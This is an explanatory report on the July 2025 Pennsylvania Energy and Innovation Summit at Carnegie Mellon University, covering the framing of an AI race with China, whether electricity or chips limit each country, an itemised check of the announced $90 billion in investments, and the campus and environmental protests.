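# The July 2025 Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at Carnegie Mellon University

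## What was the summit, and why was it framed as a race with China?

The Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit was a one-day, invitation-only conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 15 July 2025. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican elected in 2024, hosted it, and President Donald Trump headlined the closing session. The summit focused on electricity for artificial intelligence, including who would build the power plants and data centers that AI companies want and why they should build them in Pennsylvania. McCormick's office said the investment plans presented there totaled more than $90 billion and issued a fact sheet describing about 20 of them (the "summit list").

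McCormick ran the hedge fund Bridgewater before he entered politics. He credited the idea for the summit to his wife, Dina Powell McCormick, a banker who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, according to an Associated Press report, WHYY's *Trump promotes energy and tech investments at a summit in Pennsylvania* (2025). The couple used their business contacts to arrange the event and some of the deals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dave McCormick, Donald Trump announce billions in AI and energy investments* (2025). McCormick told the audience that three of the investors in the room together controlled $3 trillion, and that he was eager to see how much of it Pennsylvania could get.

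### The day and its participants

The summit began with panels in the university's McConomy Auditorium. Powell McCormick moderated the first, "The AI Race and How to Win It". The program booklet, *Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), lists five panelists: Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investment fund Mubadala; Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm; David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Farnam Jahanian, Carnegie Mellon's president. Two of the five had formal ties to China. Al Mubarak is also the United Arab Emirates' presidential special envoy there, and Haas sits on the board of Arm China.

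The second panel was about Pennsylvania's assets. Toby Rice, whose Pittsburgh company EQT is the largest natural gas producer in the United States, moderated a discussion among Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Bruce Flatt of the investment firm Brookfield, the television host Mike Rowe and others. On a third panel, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, sat beside McCormick and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services. Hall (2025) recounted in *McCormick and Trump tout $90 billion for Pa. in AI development* that Shapiro had announced a month earlier that the company would spend $20 billion on two sites in the state. Between sessions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU*, guests walked through an exhibition where a leopard-spotted robot dog greeted them and the university's researchers showed their work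 on nuclear fusion, among many other displays.

Trump began speaking at 3:37 p.m. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at the Inaugural Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania* (2025), gives the location as the auditorium, though reporters who covered the session described a gymnasium. The roundtable lasted an hour, and Trump talked for about half of it, according to the timings in Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). The other speakers were McCormick, four cabinet secretaries (Lutnick, Scott Bessent of the Treasury, Doug Burgum of the Interior and Chris Wright of Energy) and people with projects to present, including Gray, Ruth Porat of Google and Dan Sumner of the nuclear company Westinghouse. Brandon Bishop, treasurer of North America's Building Trades Unions, whose members would do much of the construction, also spoke. Carnegie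 Mellon University counted chief executives from about 50 companies at the session. Other guests during the day included Darren Woods of ExxonMobil, Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic.

Shapiro was the only Democratic officeholder on stage that Tuesday. John Fetterman, the state's Democratic senator, took part in an event the evening before. Both men left before Trump spoke. A small group of students protested on campus.

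### Why electricity, and why Pennsylvania

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or train and run AI models. AI work needs vast numbers of specialized chips running together, which use electricity both for computing and for cooling. Describing the scale in an interview for Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says Pennsylvania is poised to fuel the AI revolution* (2025), Lutnick said that AI chips "are the size of a refrigerator". That is actually the size of a cabinet holding dozens of chips, but AI computing does need a lot of power.

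Engineers measure that power in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Route Fifty's *‘This is a competition we have to win’* (2025) reports that a data center the cloud company CoreWeave planned for Lancaster, in southeastern Pennsylvania, would start at 100 MW and could grow to 300 MW. A handful of sites like that would use a large reactor's entire output. Gray told the first panel that American power use could rise 40 to 50 percent within a decade. Trump recalled an adviser telling him that the country would need to double its electricity for AI, and added that even this was too low.

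Pennsylvania cannot plan for that demand alone, because it shares its grid. An organization called PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market for Pennsylvania, all or part of a dozen other states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. A new data center in Ohio therefore draws on the same supply that a Pennsylvania plant feeds. One way around the problem is co-location, or building a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. Gray called this the "special sauce" of Blackstone's plans for the northeast of the state, where gas is nearby and the company would not have to pay for long pipelines.

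The state's pitch centered on gas. Pennsylvania is the country's second-largest gas producer and lies over the Marcellus Shale, a vast underground gas deposit, according to The Allegheny Front's *Trump came to Pittsburgh to promote AI in Pennsylvania* (2025). It also has a large fleet of nuclear plants. In his office's release that morning, *Senator Dave McCormick and President Donald J. Trump to Announce* (2025), McCormick also cited the state's skilled workforce, its universities and its location within reach of more than half the US population. Carnegie Mellon was an obvious venue because it is among the leading American universities for AI and robotics, and Google has offices nearby.

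There was also an electoral reason to hold the event in Pennsylvania, a swing state that was critical to Trump's victories in 2016 and 2024. Trump had addressed his promises of "energy dominance" and the return of coal to the state's gas and coal industry. McCormick had just taken a Senate seat from a long-serving Democrat, and Shapiro was a likely contender for the White House in 2028. All three could benefit from construction jobs they could take credit for, and that probably did as much as competition with China to bring them to the same campus.

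### The argument from the race

A claim about national rivalry tied the parts of the summit together, though no single speaker laid it out in full. The argument was that leadership in AI will decide economic and military power, and that AI runs on electricity, so the United States must build gas, nuclear and grid capacity quickly. To do that, the argument went, it must cut the time that permits and rules take.

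In his welcoming remarks, McCormick said that if the United States did not lead the AI revolution "on our own terms", it would hand its infrastructure, its data and its "way of life to the Chinese Communist Party". Fontaine, Troy and Swift (2025) reported in *Trump joins McCormick at CMU to tout $90B energy and AI investment* that other panelists spoke of a "war" as well as a race, and that several recalled Pittsburgh's steel for the Allied forces in the Second World War. Axios' *Pittsburgh wants to lead the next economic revolution* (2025) also used military language, stating that "The AI arms race is here". At a later shale gas conference in Pennsylvania, Burgum described winning the AI arms race as one of the administration's highest priorities, according to Washington Examiner's *Burgum hails Pennsylvania as energy powerhouse at Shale Insight Conference*.

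Amodei gave the most concrete example of what AI might do for security. He said it could find "a needle in a haystack", such as signs of "the next September 11th", because it can connect facts across far more data than people can. This is a fair reason for a government to want good AI, but a weaker reason to fear coming second to China, since an intelligence agency could use capable software to look for terrorists even if China had something better.

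On the second link, Gray said, "Unless we get the energy side of this right, we can't pursue this." Anthropic went further that day in *Investing in energy to secure America's AI future*, arguing that the country controlling the energy for the most advanced models will shape innovation, economic competitiveness and democratic values. Sacks wanted to "drill, baby, drill" and "build, baby, build", as The Allegheny Front reported in *Pennsylvania is ‘poised to lead the next era’ in AI and energy*. Lutnick listed coal, gas and nuclear as energy sources. Trump described the grid as old, fragile and decades from repair, and proposed letting AI companies build their own power plants alongside their data centers and sell any surplus back to the grid.

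The remaining obstacle was permits. "You can't regulate your way to winning an innovation competition," Sacks said. Trump introduced Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, as the most important man on the platform, saying Zeldin could issue a permit for the world's largest power plant "in about a week" and one for a nuclear plant in perhaps two weeks. Brendan Bechtel, head of the construction company Bechtel, wanted something more lasting, a bipartisan federal permitting law. He predicted that if Congress did not pass one by the end of the year, it would not do so for a generation.

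Most of the people making this argument had something to sell or build, which doesn't make them wrong but does mean they were not neutral judges of how urgent the building was. Gray was announcing data centers and gas plants, Bechtel is a construction company, and Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power.

### Where Shapiro and McCormick agreed

Shapiro also used the race framing, and he wanted Pennsylvanians to do the work. "This is a global race for both energy dominance and AI dominance," he said. Other Pennsylvania Democrats used similar language. Representative Chris Deluzio could not attend, but his spokeswoman told Fontaine and colleagues that he "knows that we are in a global race with Communist China on AI".

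The governor and the senator agreed on the need for speed. In November 2024 Shapiro had created the Permit Fast Track, a state program that expedites permits for selected large projects. McCormick wanted the same urgency and said that officials needed to be "aligned at all levels". Asked whether haste would compromise health and safety, Shapiro told Hall that the state was doing better on both than ever and was simply "moving really, really quickly". Gray said that both parties' support, which he could not get for projects in many states, had helped bring Blackstone to Pennsylvania.

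But Shapiro also warned that the budget law Trump had signed on 4 July, which cut tax credits for clean energy, would "gut 26,000 energy jobs", and he found it ironic to be discussing energy jobs in the same month. He distinguished the day's press releases from actual construction and promised to hold the companies to their commitments. His policy on data centers changed later.

### Does electricity decide the race?

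Lutnick said, "We have the capacity to drive the AI revolution in America. China does not." He had just listed Alaska, shale, oil and natural gas, so he may have meant only that China has less of those fuels. If he meant electricity, he was wrong. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times the American figure, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), a report for Singapore's *Straits Times*. Lutnick had partly conceded this on the same panel when he complained that China was opening a new coal plant every week.

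Trump was better informed on this than his commerce secretary. He told the roundtable that he had seen a board outside showing how much electricity China makes, and promised that the United States would end up making more. The 2025 figures imply American output of about 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, so even the doubling Trump talked about would not reach what China already generates. China plans to add another 1,500 GW of capacity from 2026 to 2030. Two-thirds of that growth should come from renewables, which run for fewer hours than gas or nuclear plants, so the capacity figure somewhat overstates the likely gain in output, but China's output is clearly growing.

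Trump wrongly said at the summit that China does not have many windmills, a claim he had also made in a cabinet meeting the week before. In *Donald Trump said China has ‘very, very few’ wind farms*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2025) found that China had about 44 percent of the world's wind capacity, more than any other country and almost three times as much as the United States. Mediaite's *Trump Claims China Doesn’t Have Any Windmills* put China's capacity at about 444 GW in February 2025. The mistake matters because Trump was telling AI companies to power their sites with nuclear, gas or coal and to leave out wind, which he said "doesn't work", while China, the rival he wanted to beat, was relying heavily on it.

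Total generation is a crude measure because China has about four times as many people as the United States and far more heavy industry, which together use most of its electricity. A better test is what its AI data centers lack. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, tried this for a site that the Chinese technology company Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out from them how much power the buildings could handle, and then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

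Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has an estimated computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only an eighth of Colossus 2.

A lack of electricity does not explain the gap. Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant and attribute Huawei's weakness to its chips, which US export controls have held back. Huawei's main AI chip does about three-quarters as much computation as an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times as much as an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the part of Horinger now in operation has about 170 MW of power for its computers. That is less than CoreWeave's single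 project in Lancaster could use at full size. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of capacity a year, so it can supply a few hundred more megawatts to a flagship site if it has chips to put there.

The same pattern holds nationally. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei also lacks enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI researchers calculate that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

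If electricity decided the race, China would be ahead. Trump came closer to identifying the American advantage when he said the country was "way ahead of China" and gave as one reason that "we have the great chips". On this evidence, the American lead in late 2026 owes more to chip design and export controls than to Pennsylvania's natural gas.

The best reply is that the two countries are short of different things. American companies can buy chips but need power to run them, so electricity may still be what limits the United States. Yew and Wen give reasons for thinking so. Transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, and waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned Washington that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds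 AI supercomputers, calls electricity the key constraint and expects China to overtake everyone in computing power partly because of it. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, also presented electricity as Washington's weak point. OpenAI, Musk and Chinese state media are interested parties, but the delays are real. China's surplus of power will also matter much more if its chip industry catches up.

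I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes.

The argument about competing with China supports building power supply quickly. It also supports co-location, since a plant beside the data center avoids the wait for a long transmission line. It does not justify excluding wind. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the same case about China to Congress in 2025 and asked for energy "in all forms", renewable or not. Faster permits would also not be enough, because the United States does not make enough of the transformers that power plants and the grid require. It imports many of them, some from China.

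## What made up the $90 billion, and how much of it was new?

The announced total changed several times. The day before the summit, Axios' *Trump, McCormick plan $70 billion in AI, energy announcements for Pennsylvania* reported a total of $70 billion, based on a preview from the organizers. On the day of the summit, McCormick's office put it at more than $90 billion. Trump told the roundtable that data centers made up over $36 billion of the investments and "new energy infrastructure" over $56 billion, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Those figures add up to $92 billion, the number the White House used the next day in *President Trump Announces $92+ Billion in AI, Energy Powerhouse Investments* (2025). In *One Year Later, Pennsylvania's Energy and Innovation Summit Investments Are on Track* (2026), McCormick's office again put the total at more than $90 billion, but divided it into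 about $50 billion for energy and $40 billion for data centers.

The summit list makes it possible to check these totals.

### The list and its arithmetic

The amounts and job figures below come from the July 2025 list, which the local news site TalkErie reprinted in full as *More than $90 billion in investments announced* (2025). Most of the locations come from the *2025 Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet*, which McCormick's office issued a year later. The last column sorts the items by what the companies had committed to. The job figures mix construction jobs, permanent jobs and jobs per year, so they can't be added together.

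| Company | Place | Amount | Promised jobs | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone, with QTS and PPL | Northeast Pennsylvania | $25 billion | 6,000 construction, 3,000 permanent | Planned data centers and gas plants |
| FirstEnergy | 56 of 67 counties | $15 billion | More than 40 new hires | Utility spending plan, including running costs |
| Homer City Redevelopment | Indiana County | $15 billion | 10,000 construction, 1,000 on site | Gas purchase, agreed in principle |
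| PA Data Center Partners and PowerHouse | Near Carlisle, Cumberland County | $15 billion | None given | Planned data centers, later described as only "previewed" |
| PPL | Several counties | $6.8 billion | 3,400 | Utility grid spending through 2028 |
| CoreWeave | Lancaster | $6 billion | 600 construction, 175 permanent | Stated intent to equip a data center |
| Westinghouse | Southwest Pennsylvania | $6 billion | 15,000 | Estimated economic impact |
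| Energy Capital Partners | York County | $5 billion | 2,500 construction | Planned data center |
| Frontier Group | Shippingport, Beaver County | $3.2 billion | 15,000 construction, over 300 permanent | Planned conversion of a coal plant to gas |
| Brookfield and Google | Lancaster County | $3 billion | 300 "protected" | Signed contracts to buy power |
| Capital Power | Shamokin Dam, Snyder County | $3 billion | More than 30 permanent | $2 billion of gas purchases; the rest for the plant |
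| Constellation | Limerick, Montgomery County | $2.4 billion | 3,000 per year | Planned nuclear uprate, dependent on customers |
| Equinor | Bradford County | $1.6 billion | 1,000 per year, direct and indirect | Gas production |
| Enbridge | Northern Pennsylvania | $1 billion | None given | Pipeline expansion, projects still to be named |
| TC Energy | Fulton County | $400 million | None given | Pipeline modernization |
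| GE Vernova | Charleroi, Washington County | Up to $100 million | 250 | Factory investment |
| Meta and Anthropic | Carnegie Mellon University and statewide | $4.5 million together | None given | Grants for startups, research and teaching |
| Google | Statewide | None given | None given | Free AI training |
| Energy Innovation Center Infrastructure Academy | Pittsburgh | None given | Could affect 7,000 | Planned training center |

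The amounts come to about $93.5 billion without the Carlisle hub and $108.5 billion with it. The lower figure better fits the original total of "more than $90 billion", which suggests that the total left the hub out, even though McCormick's office listed it in July 2025 among the investments announced that day. A year later the office described the hub as "previewed at the Summit but not announced". The hub's $15 billion also explains why RCR Wireless' *Inside the deals driving Pennsylvania's AI and energy boom* counted over $50 billion in data centers when Trump counted $36 billion.

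Trump's split of $36 billion for data centers and $56 billion for energy is close to the listed amounts. Blackstone, CoreWeave and Energy Capital Partners total exactly $36 billion, and everything else on the list totals $57.5 billion. This grouping counts all of Blackstone's money as data center investment, although some of it is for power plants. McCormick's later split of $50 billion and $40 billion fits the list less well and looks like loose rounding.

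At the summit, McCormick called the package the largest corporate investment in the state's history, well ahead of Amazon's $20 billion plan, according to the technology news site Technical.ly. Amazon's plan is not on the list, and he was comparing it with the combined plans of more than 15 companies.

### The three data center plans

Blackstone's $25 billion is more than a quarter of the total. The money would come from the firm's infrastructure and real estate funds, and QTS, a data center company that Blackstone bought in 2021, would develop and run the sites. Blackstone (2025) said that QTS had secured several pieces of land in northeastern Pennsylvania. The firm expected construction to begin by the end of 2028, subject to permits and utility approvals, and to take about ten years, which would spread the $25 billion into the late 2030s at an average of $2.5 billion a year. Blackstone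 also predicted that its spending would "catalyze" another $60 billion, which McCormick's office left out of the total.

The power plants belong to a joint venture owned 51 percent by PPL, an electricity company based in Allentown, and 49 percent by Blackstone. The venture plans to build gas plants over the Marcellus and Utica shale and sell their output under long-term contracts to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. PPL (2025) acknowledged that the partners had land and were talking to pipeline companies and turbine makers, but that they needed signed customers before they could build and had none.

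PPL wanted the plants because new data centers could leave the area short of power. Developers had approached its Pennsylvania utility about more than 60 GW of possible data centers, of which over 13 GW had reached advanced planning. If all 13 GW were built, PPL expected the area to be 6 GW short of generation within five to six years. It estimated that filling that gap with gas plants would cost about $15 billion, and it expected other power producers to build some of them. PPL planned "front-of-the-meter" plants, which connect to the public grid, a looser arrangement than the co-location Gray described on stage, even if the plants end up close to the data centers.

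CoreWeave's project in Lancaster was further along. The company announced its "intent to commit" more than $6 billion to equip the data center, which could grow from 100 MW to 300 MW. Some reports gave the figure as "up to" $6 billion. CoreWeave would be the tenant, while Chirisa Technology Parks and Machine Investment Group developed the site, so much of CoreWeave's money would presumably go on Nvidia chips and the machinery around them, which Pennsylvania does not make. The company expected about 70 permanent jobs at launch, and the 175 on the list only later.

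Energy Capital Partners, an investment firm, planned a $5 billion data center at its York 2 Energy Center, an 828 MW plant in Peach Bottom Township that runs mainly on gas, according to the Central Penn Business Journal. This is the clearest case of co-location on the list, since the power plant already existed. The firm also planned 51 community solar projects, enough for 24,000 homes. These projects, mentioned only in the details, are a minor exception to the Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that the summit's projects included no solar.

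### Buying gas and buying power

McCormick's office counted $15 billion for Homer City, where Homer City Redevelopment is turning the site of what was once Pennsylvania's largest coal plant into a 4.4 GW gas plant with data centers around it. The $15 billion is for fuel that the project would buy from Toby Rice's company, EQT. It does not include the $10 billion cost of the project itself, which the owners had already announced on 2 April, as Levy (2025) reported in *Pennsylvania just demolished its largest coal plant*.

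The agreement was "in principle", and the two sides had not fixed a price. Homer City Redevelopment's release gave no dollar amount, only a volume of up to 665,000 MMBtu a day (an MMBtu is a million British thermal units, the usual unit for pricing gas). Rice told S&P Global, in *US producer EQT unlocks growth option* (2025), that the buyer would pay a regional market index plus the cost of pipelines. That index averaged $1.71 per MMBtu in 2024. At that price, the full volume would cost about $415 million a year before pipeline charges, and spending $15 billion would take about 36 years. At the $4 to $5 that EQT expected, it would take 12 to 15 years. The $15 billion is therefore a forecast of a fuel bill, based on an assumption about gas prices. According to Rice, EQT and some of its buyers disagreed about that assumption.

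The gas might not come from new production either. Rice said EQT intended to grow to meet the demand but could also redirect gas it already sold in the region.

The list counts fuel inconsistently. EQT agreed on the same day to supply even more gas to Frontier Group's plant at Shippingport, but McCormick's office counted only the plant's $3.2 billion conversion and left out the gas. If it had also counted the project instead of the fuel at Homer City, $10 billion would have replaced $15 billion and the total would have been $88.5 billion, just short of the headline figure. Capital Power's $3 billion also includes $2 billion for gas bought in the state over ten years.

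Brookfield's deal with Google is also a purchase. On 15 July the two companies signed a national framework agreement that lets Google buy power from up to 3,000 MW of Brookfield's hydroelectric capacity. The first two contracts cover the Holtwood and Safe Harbor dams on the Susquehanna River, which have a combined capacity of 670 MW. Both are power purchase agreements, under which Google buys a plant's electricity for 20 years, and together they represent more than $3 billion of power, according to Brookfield (2025).

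The dams in Google's $3 billion deal with Brookfield were already running, although McCormick's office described it as a deal to "repower" them and "generate 670 megawatts", which makes the power sound new. One of them, Safe Harbor, supplies the railroad company Amtrak and will continue to. Brookfield was renewing the dams' federal licenses, and some of Google's money may well pay for overhauls that keep them going. But Utility Dive reported the $3 billion as revenue from the contracts, and the announcement gave no separate figure for construction. Joseph Bowring, who monitors the PJM market, had been urging federal regulators to make data centers bring new power plants with them, because supply was tight and a data center that buys existing output leaves less for everyone else.

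Google announced a second, much larger figure that day, and several accounts conflated the two. In her speech, published as *Expanding energy capacity, innovation and opportunity in the AI-driven economy* (2025), Porat said that Google would invest more than $25 billion in data centers and AI infrastructure over two years "across states" in the PJM region, in addition to the hydropower deal. She did not say how much would go to Pennsylvania. The $25 billion is not on the summit list, but in *President Trump Solidifies U.S. Position as Leader in AI* (2025), the White House named it first among the investments in its "over $90 billion" for Pennsylvania. Adding it to the list would give $118.5 billion, so the White House's total did not include it.

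### Utility plans and an economic estimate

FirstEnergy is the largest electric utility in Pennsylvania, and its $15 billion was its ordinary budget for the state. On the day of the summit, FirstEnergy (2025) said the money would cover infrastructure but also "people, processes and facilities". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Brian Tierney, told investors that through 2029 the company would spend $4.3 billion on local distribution lines, $5.5 billion on long-distance transmission and more than $5 billion, about a third of the total, on operating expenses (MarketBeat, *FirstEnergy Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

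Tierney told the same investors that the company was keeping its five-year capital plan for all its states at $28 billion, though he added that Pennsylvania's growth would eventually require spending "well beyond our current plan". Any new FirstEnergy investment prompted by the summit should have appeared in that plan. The company recovers its capital spending through customers' rates, so Pennsylvanians will pay for most of this pledge in their electricity bills.

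PPL's $6.8 billion for the grid through 2028 is similar, though PPL linked it more directly to data centers. The money pays for wires and substations that the data centers can't run without. But utilities always have capital plans, so spending like this would belong on a list of investments in Pennsylvania in almost any year.

Westinghouse's $6 billion is an estimate of the economic activity that would reach Pennsylvania's suppliers and workers if somebody ordered its reactors, not an investment. The company, based near Pittsburgh, wants ten of its large AP1000 reactors under construction in the United States by 2030. According to Westinghouse, its interim chief executive, Dan Sumner, estimated that this would create $75 billion of economic value nationally, including $6 billion in Pennsylvania. Audacy's *Westinghouse's nuclear plan would mean $6 billion in PA, 15k new jobs* pointed out that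 nobody had said where the reactors would be built. They could all be outside Pennsylvania.

Sorting the whole $93.5 billion this way gives the following result.

| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gas purchases (Homer City and Capital Power) | $17.0 billion |
| Hydropower purchases (Google) | $3.0 billion |
| Estimated economic impact (Westinghouse) | $6.0 billion |
| Operating expenses (FirstEnergy) | $5.2 billion |
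| Utility capital plans (FirstEnergy and PPL) | $16.6 billion |
| All other building, equipment and gas production | $45.7 billion |

About $31 billion, a third of the total, was not for construction, and another $17 billion was for grid work by utilities. Blackstone accounts for more than half of the remaining $45.7 billion. Excluding those two categories reduces the energy total the most. Of the $57.5 billion outside the three data center plans, only $9.7 billion was for building or expanding facilities beyond the utilities' own plans. Any Blackstone money spent on gas plants would add to that. Most of what Trump called "new energy infrastructure" was fuel, electricity from existing dams, utility budgets and an economic forecast.

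The list also left out the $10 billion Homer City project and the $15 billion Carlisle hub. Adding them would bring planned building outside the utilities to about $71 billion. So $90 billion did not wildly exaggerate what companies hoped to build in Pennsylvania, but it was a poor measure of what they had committed to build and a worse one of what they had decided to build because of the summit.

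### Earlier announcements and the senator's reply

Many of the projects were not new in July 2025. Technical.ly (2026) found that some dated back years, even to the Biden administration, and that some of the amounts McCormick's office gave did not match what the companies had pledged. Its reporters had first mapped every project on the senator's list the week after the summit, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Pennsylvania's AI infrastructure boom*. McCormick's office did not immediately answer the site's request for comment on the discrepancies.

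Other projects were also under way before the summit. State regulators approved $1.42 billion of FirstEnergy's Pennsylvania grid work in December 2024, while Biden was still president, according to FirstEnergy (2024). CoreWeave's chief executive told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Lancaster project had been in the works for about four years. One of the project's developers bought the site, a pair of former printing plants, in February 2025, according to CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave to Deploy $6B for Pennsylvania Data Center*. Capital Power announced its purchase of the Shamokin Dam plant in April, as S&P Global (2025) reported, and the partners in the Carlisle hub formed their venture earlier in July.

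The clearest dispute over an amount concerns Constellation, which owns the Limerick nuclear plant northwest of Philadelphia. McCormick's office listed $2.4 billion for an uprate, an increase in the licensed output of an existing nuclear plant, which would add 340 MW. Technical.ly reported that the company later would not confirm the sum. But the American Nuclear Society's *A big day for nuclear at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* reports that Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, announced it, so McCormick's office probably did not invent the number. Hall gave the figure as $3.4 billion. Constellation had not decided to spend the money. It said in its release that it was still "working to secure customer commitments" for the extra power, and the summit list carried the same condition.

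McCormick told Hall that companies had been working on some of the projects "for a long time" and that the summit was a catalyst. He said he offered executives a national stage and asked them, "Can you accelerate and finish?" He was confident the money would follow because publicly traded companies had made their promises in front of the president.

The president's attendance gave companies a real deadline. Brookfield and Google signed binding contracts that day, and EQT announced its first two supply deals for data center power. Bruce Flatt of Brookfield, the company behind Westinghouse, later credited the summit with helping Westinghouse reach an $80 billion agreement with the federal government, though he is not a neutral source.

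The summit moved deals forward more than it completed them. The Homer City gas deal was an agreement in principle without a fixed price. PPL and Blackstone had no customers for their power plants, Constellation had none for its extra output, and Enbridge had not yet named its pipeline projects. Announcing the plans in front of the president did not bind the companies to them. PPL's announcement included the standard legal warning to investors that the contracts its plants depended on "may not occur or may be delayed".

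## What did environmental, campus and local groups object to?

The people who protested in July 2025 cared more about who was presenting the $90 billion and what it would build than about whether the money was new. On campus, most of the anger was at Trump and at Carnegie Mellon for hosting him. Environmental groups objected to the energy plan and to Governor Shapiro's support for it.

### Trump on campus

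Carrie McDonough, a chemistry professor at the university, wrote an open letter when she learned that Trump was coming. *Trump's scheduled summit at Carnegie Mellon meets backlash* (Trotter, 2025) reported that 31 faculty and staff and 10 students and alumni signed it. The letter accused his administration of terminating research grants, persecuting transgender people and unjustly revoking international students' visas. It asked the university to move the summit off campus, withdraw as a host and hold a town hall before 15 July. McDonough and others met Farnam Jahanian, the university's president, on 7 July and found the leadership "generally very understanding", but the summit stayed on campus.

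The complaint about visas had a local basis because the federal government had terminated the visas of two Carnegie Mellon students in April. It reversed the decision later that month after a lawsuit.

A petition against the summit had 1,452 signatures by the end of 7 July, about 600 of them from students and 300 from alumni. Axios' *Trump visit sparks protests at Pittsburgh AI summit* reported roughly 1,500. Payday Report's *PATCO Strikers & "The Fence" Painters Protest Trump at CMU's AI Summit* reported more than 2,000, although a professor it quoted said "nearly 2,000". People were probably still signing between the counts.

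The sharpest dispute was over the Fence, a century-old campus landmark that students paint with messages and guard overnight. On the night of 14 July the College Democrats painted "No Rapists On Our Campus" on it, because a civil jury had found Trump liable for sexual abuse in 2023. *Fence fight* (Trotter, 2025) reports that they left it unguarded, believing they had been assured that nobody would touch it, but Payday Report wrote that Trump's security had dispersed them. By 8 a.m. the Fence had been painted black. The students restored their message at 11, and before noon university staff were covering it with white paint. The dean of students told the students that Jahanian had made the decision.

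The university called the message "anonymous" and "ad hominem", and pointed out that it had left earlier slogans against the summit in place. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania said the repainting was ironic but legal because Carnegie Mellon is a private institution.

The march that afternoon was much larger than the protest on campus. It filled about two blocks of Forbes Avenue, and estimates of the crowd run from hundreds to nearly 1,000. Many marchers had come about Medicaid, immigration or cuts to HIV programs rather than data centers. Police in riot gear stopped the march at Craig Street. At about 5:30 p.m., after most people had gone home, a smaller group confronted guests leaving for a private event at the Carnegie Museums, and police used pepper spray. Pittsburgh City Paper (2025) counted roughly thirty people in the clash and about five who were sprayed.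 Officials said the group had blocked the street, resisted orders to disperse and pulled an officer into the crowd. The officials expected no arrests.

The day before, Carnegie Mellon University had published Jahanian's reasons for hosting the summit. He wrote that universities must bring people together to express "divergent perspectives" freely, and that the summit would help the region's economy. He added that the university had openly opposed the administration on research cuts and international students. The university had also hosted Kamala Harris during the 2024 campaign, which is a good argument against turning Trump away. The appeal to open expression is weaker, given the paint and the invitation-only guest list. Robert Strauss, a Carnegie Mellon economist, told PublicSource that keeping Trump from speaking would be censorship, but that a campus might be the wrong place for a private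 event with no chance to ask questions.

### The letter to Shapiro

McDonough also objected to the plan itself, which was the environmental groups' main complaint. She told Inside Climate News that building more data centers and fueling them with more fracking (breaking up shale with high-pressure fluid to release gas) "isn't innovative" (*Trump Hails $90 Billion in Corporate Investment*).

Karen Feridun, a co-founder of the Better Path Coalition, organized a letter urging Shapiro not to attend. According to PA Environment Daily's *Environmental Advocates Oppose Gov. Shapiro’s Attendance At Sen. McCormick's Energy, A.I. Summit* (2025), 27 organizations and 14 individuals signed it. They warned that people would take his attendance as agreement with Trump's "dirty energy agenda", and said Pennsylvania had the resources and workforce to lead on renewable energy instead. Maya van Rossum, a signer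 who heads the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, called the summit "a tripling down on dirty fossil fuels". She argued that by attending, Shapiro endorsed fracking's pollution and harm to health.

She was right that Shapiro's presence mattered, since bipartisan support had helped attract Blackstone. But he had been speeding up permits and courting data centers for months, and skipping the summit would not have changed that.

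### Greenhouse gases from new gas plants

The climate objection applies most strongly to the Homer City gas plant. Tom Pike of the Clean Air Council, an environmental group, estimated that the plant could emit more than 17 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, three times as much as any power plant in the state, according to TribLive's *DEP gives preliminary nod to Homer City plant*. Groups appealing the plant's permit say it would emit more than all the cars on Pennsylvania's roads, The Allegheny Front reported in *Pa. environmental groups appeal permit for massive gas power plant*.

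The state's Department of Environmental Protection issued the air permit on 18 November 2025. Its review memo, Haley (2025), *Plan Approval No. 32-00457A*, cites a federal limit of 800 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for the seven main turbines. If the whole 4,678 MW project ran at that rate every hour of the year, it would emit about 16.4 million tons. Pike's figure is therefore close to the maximum. Actual emissions will depend on how much the plant runs, which could be a lot because data centers operate day and night.

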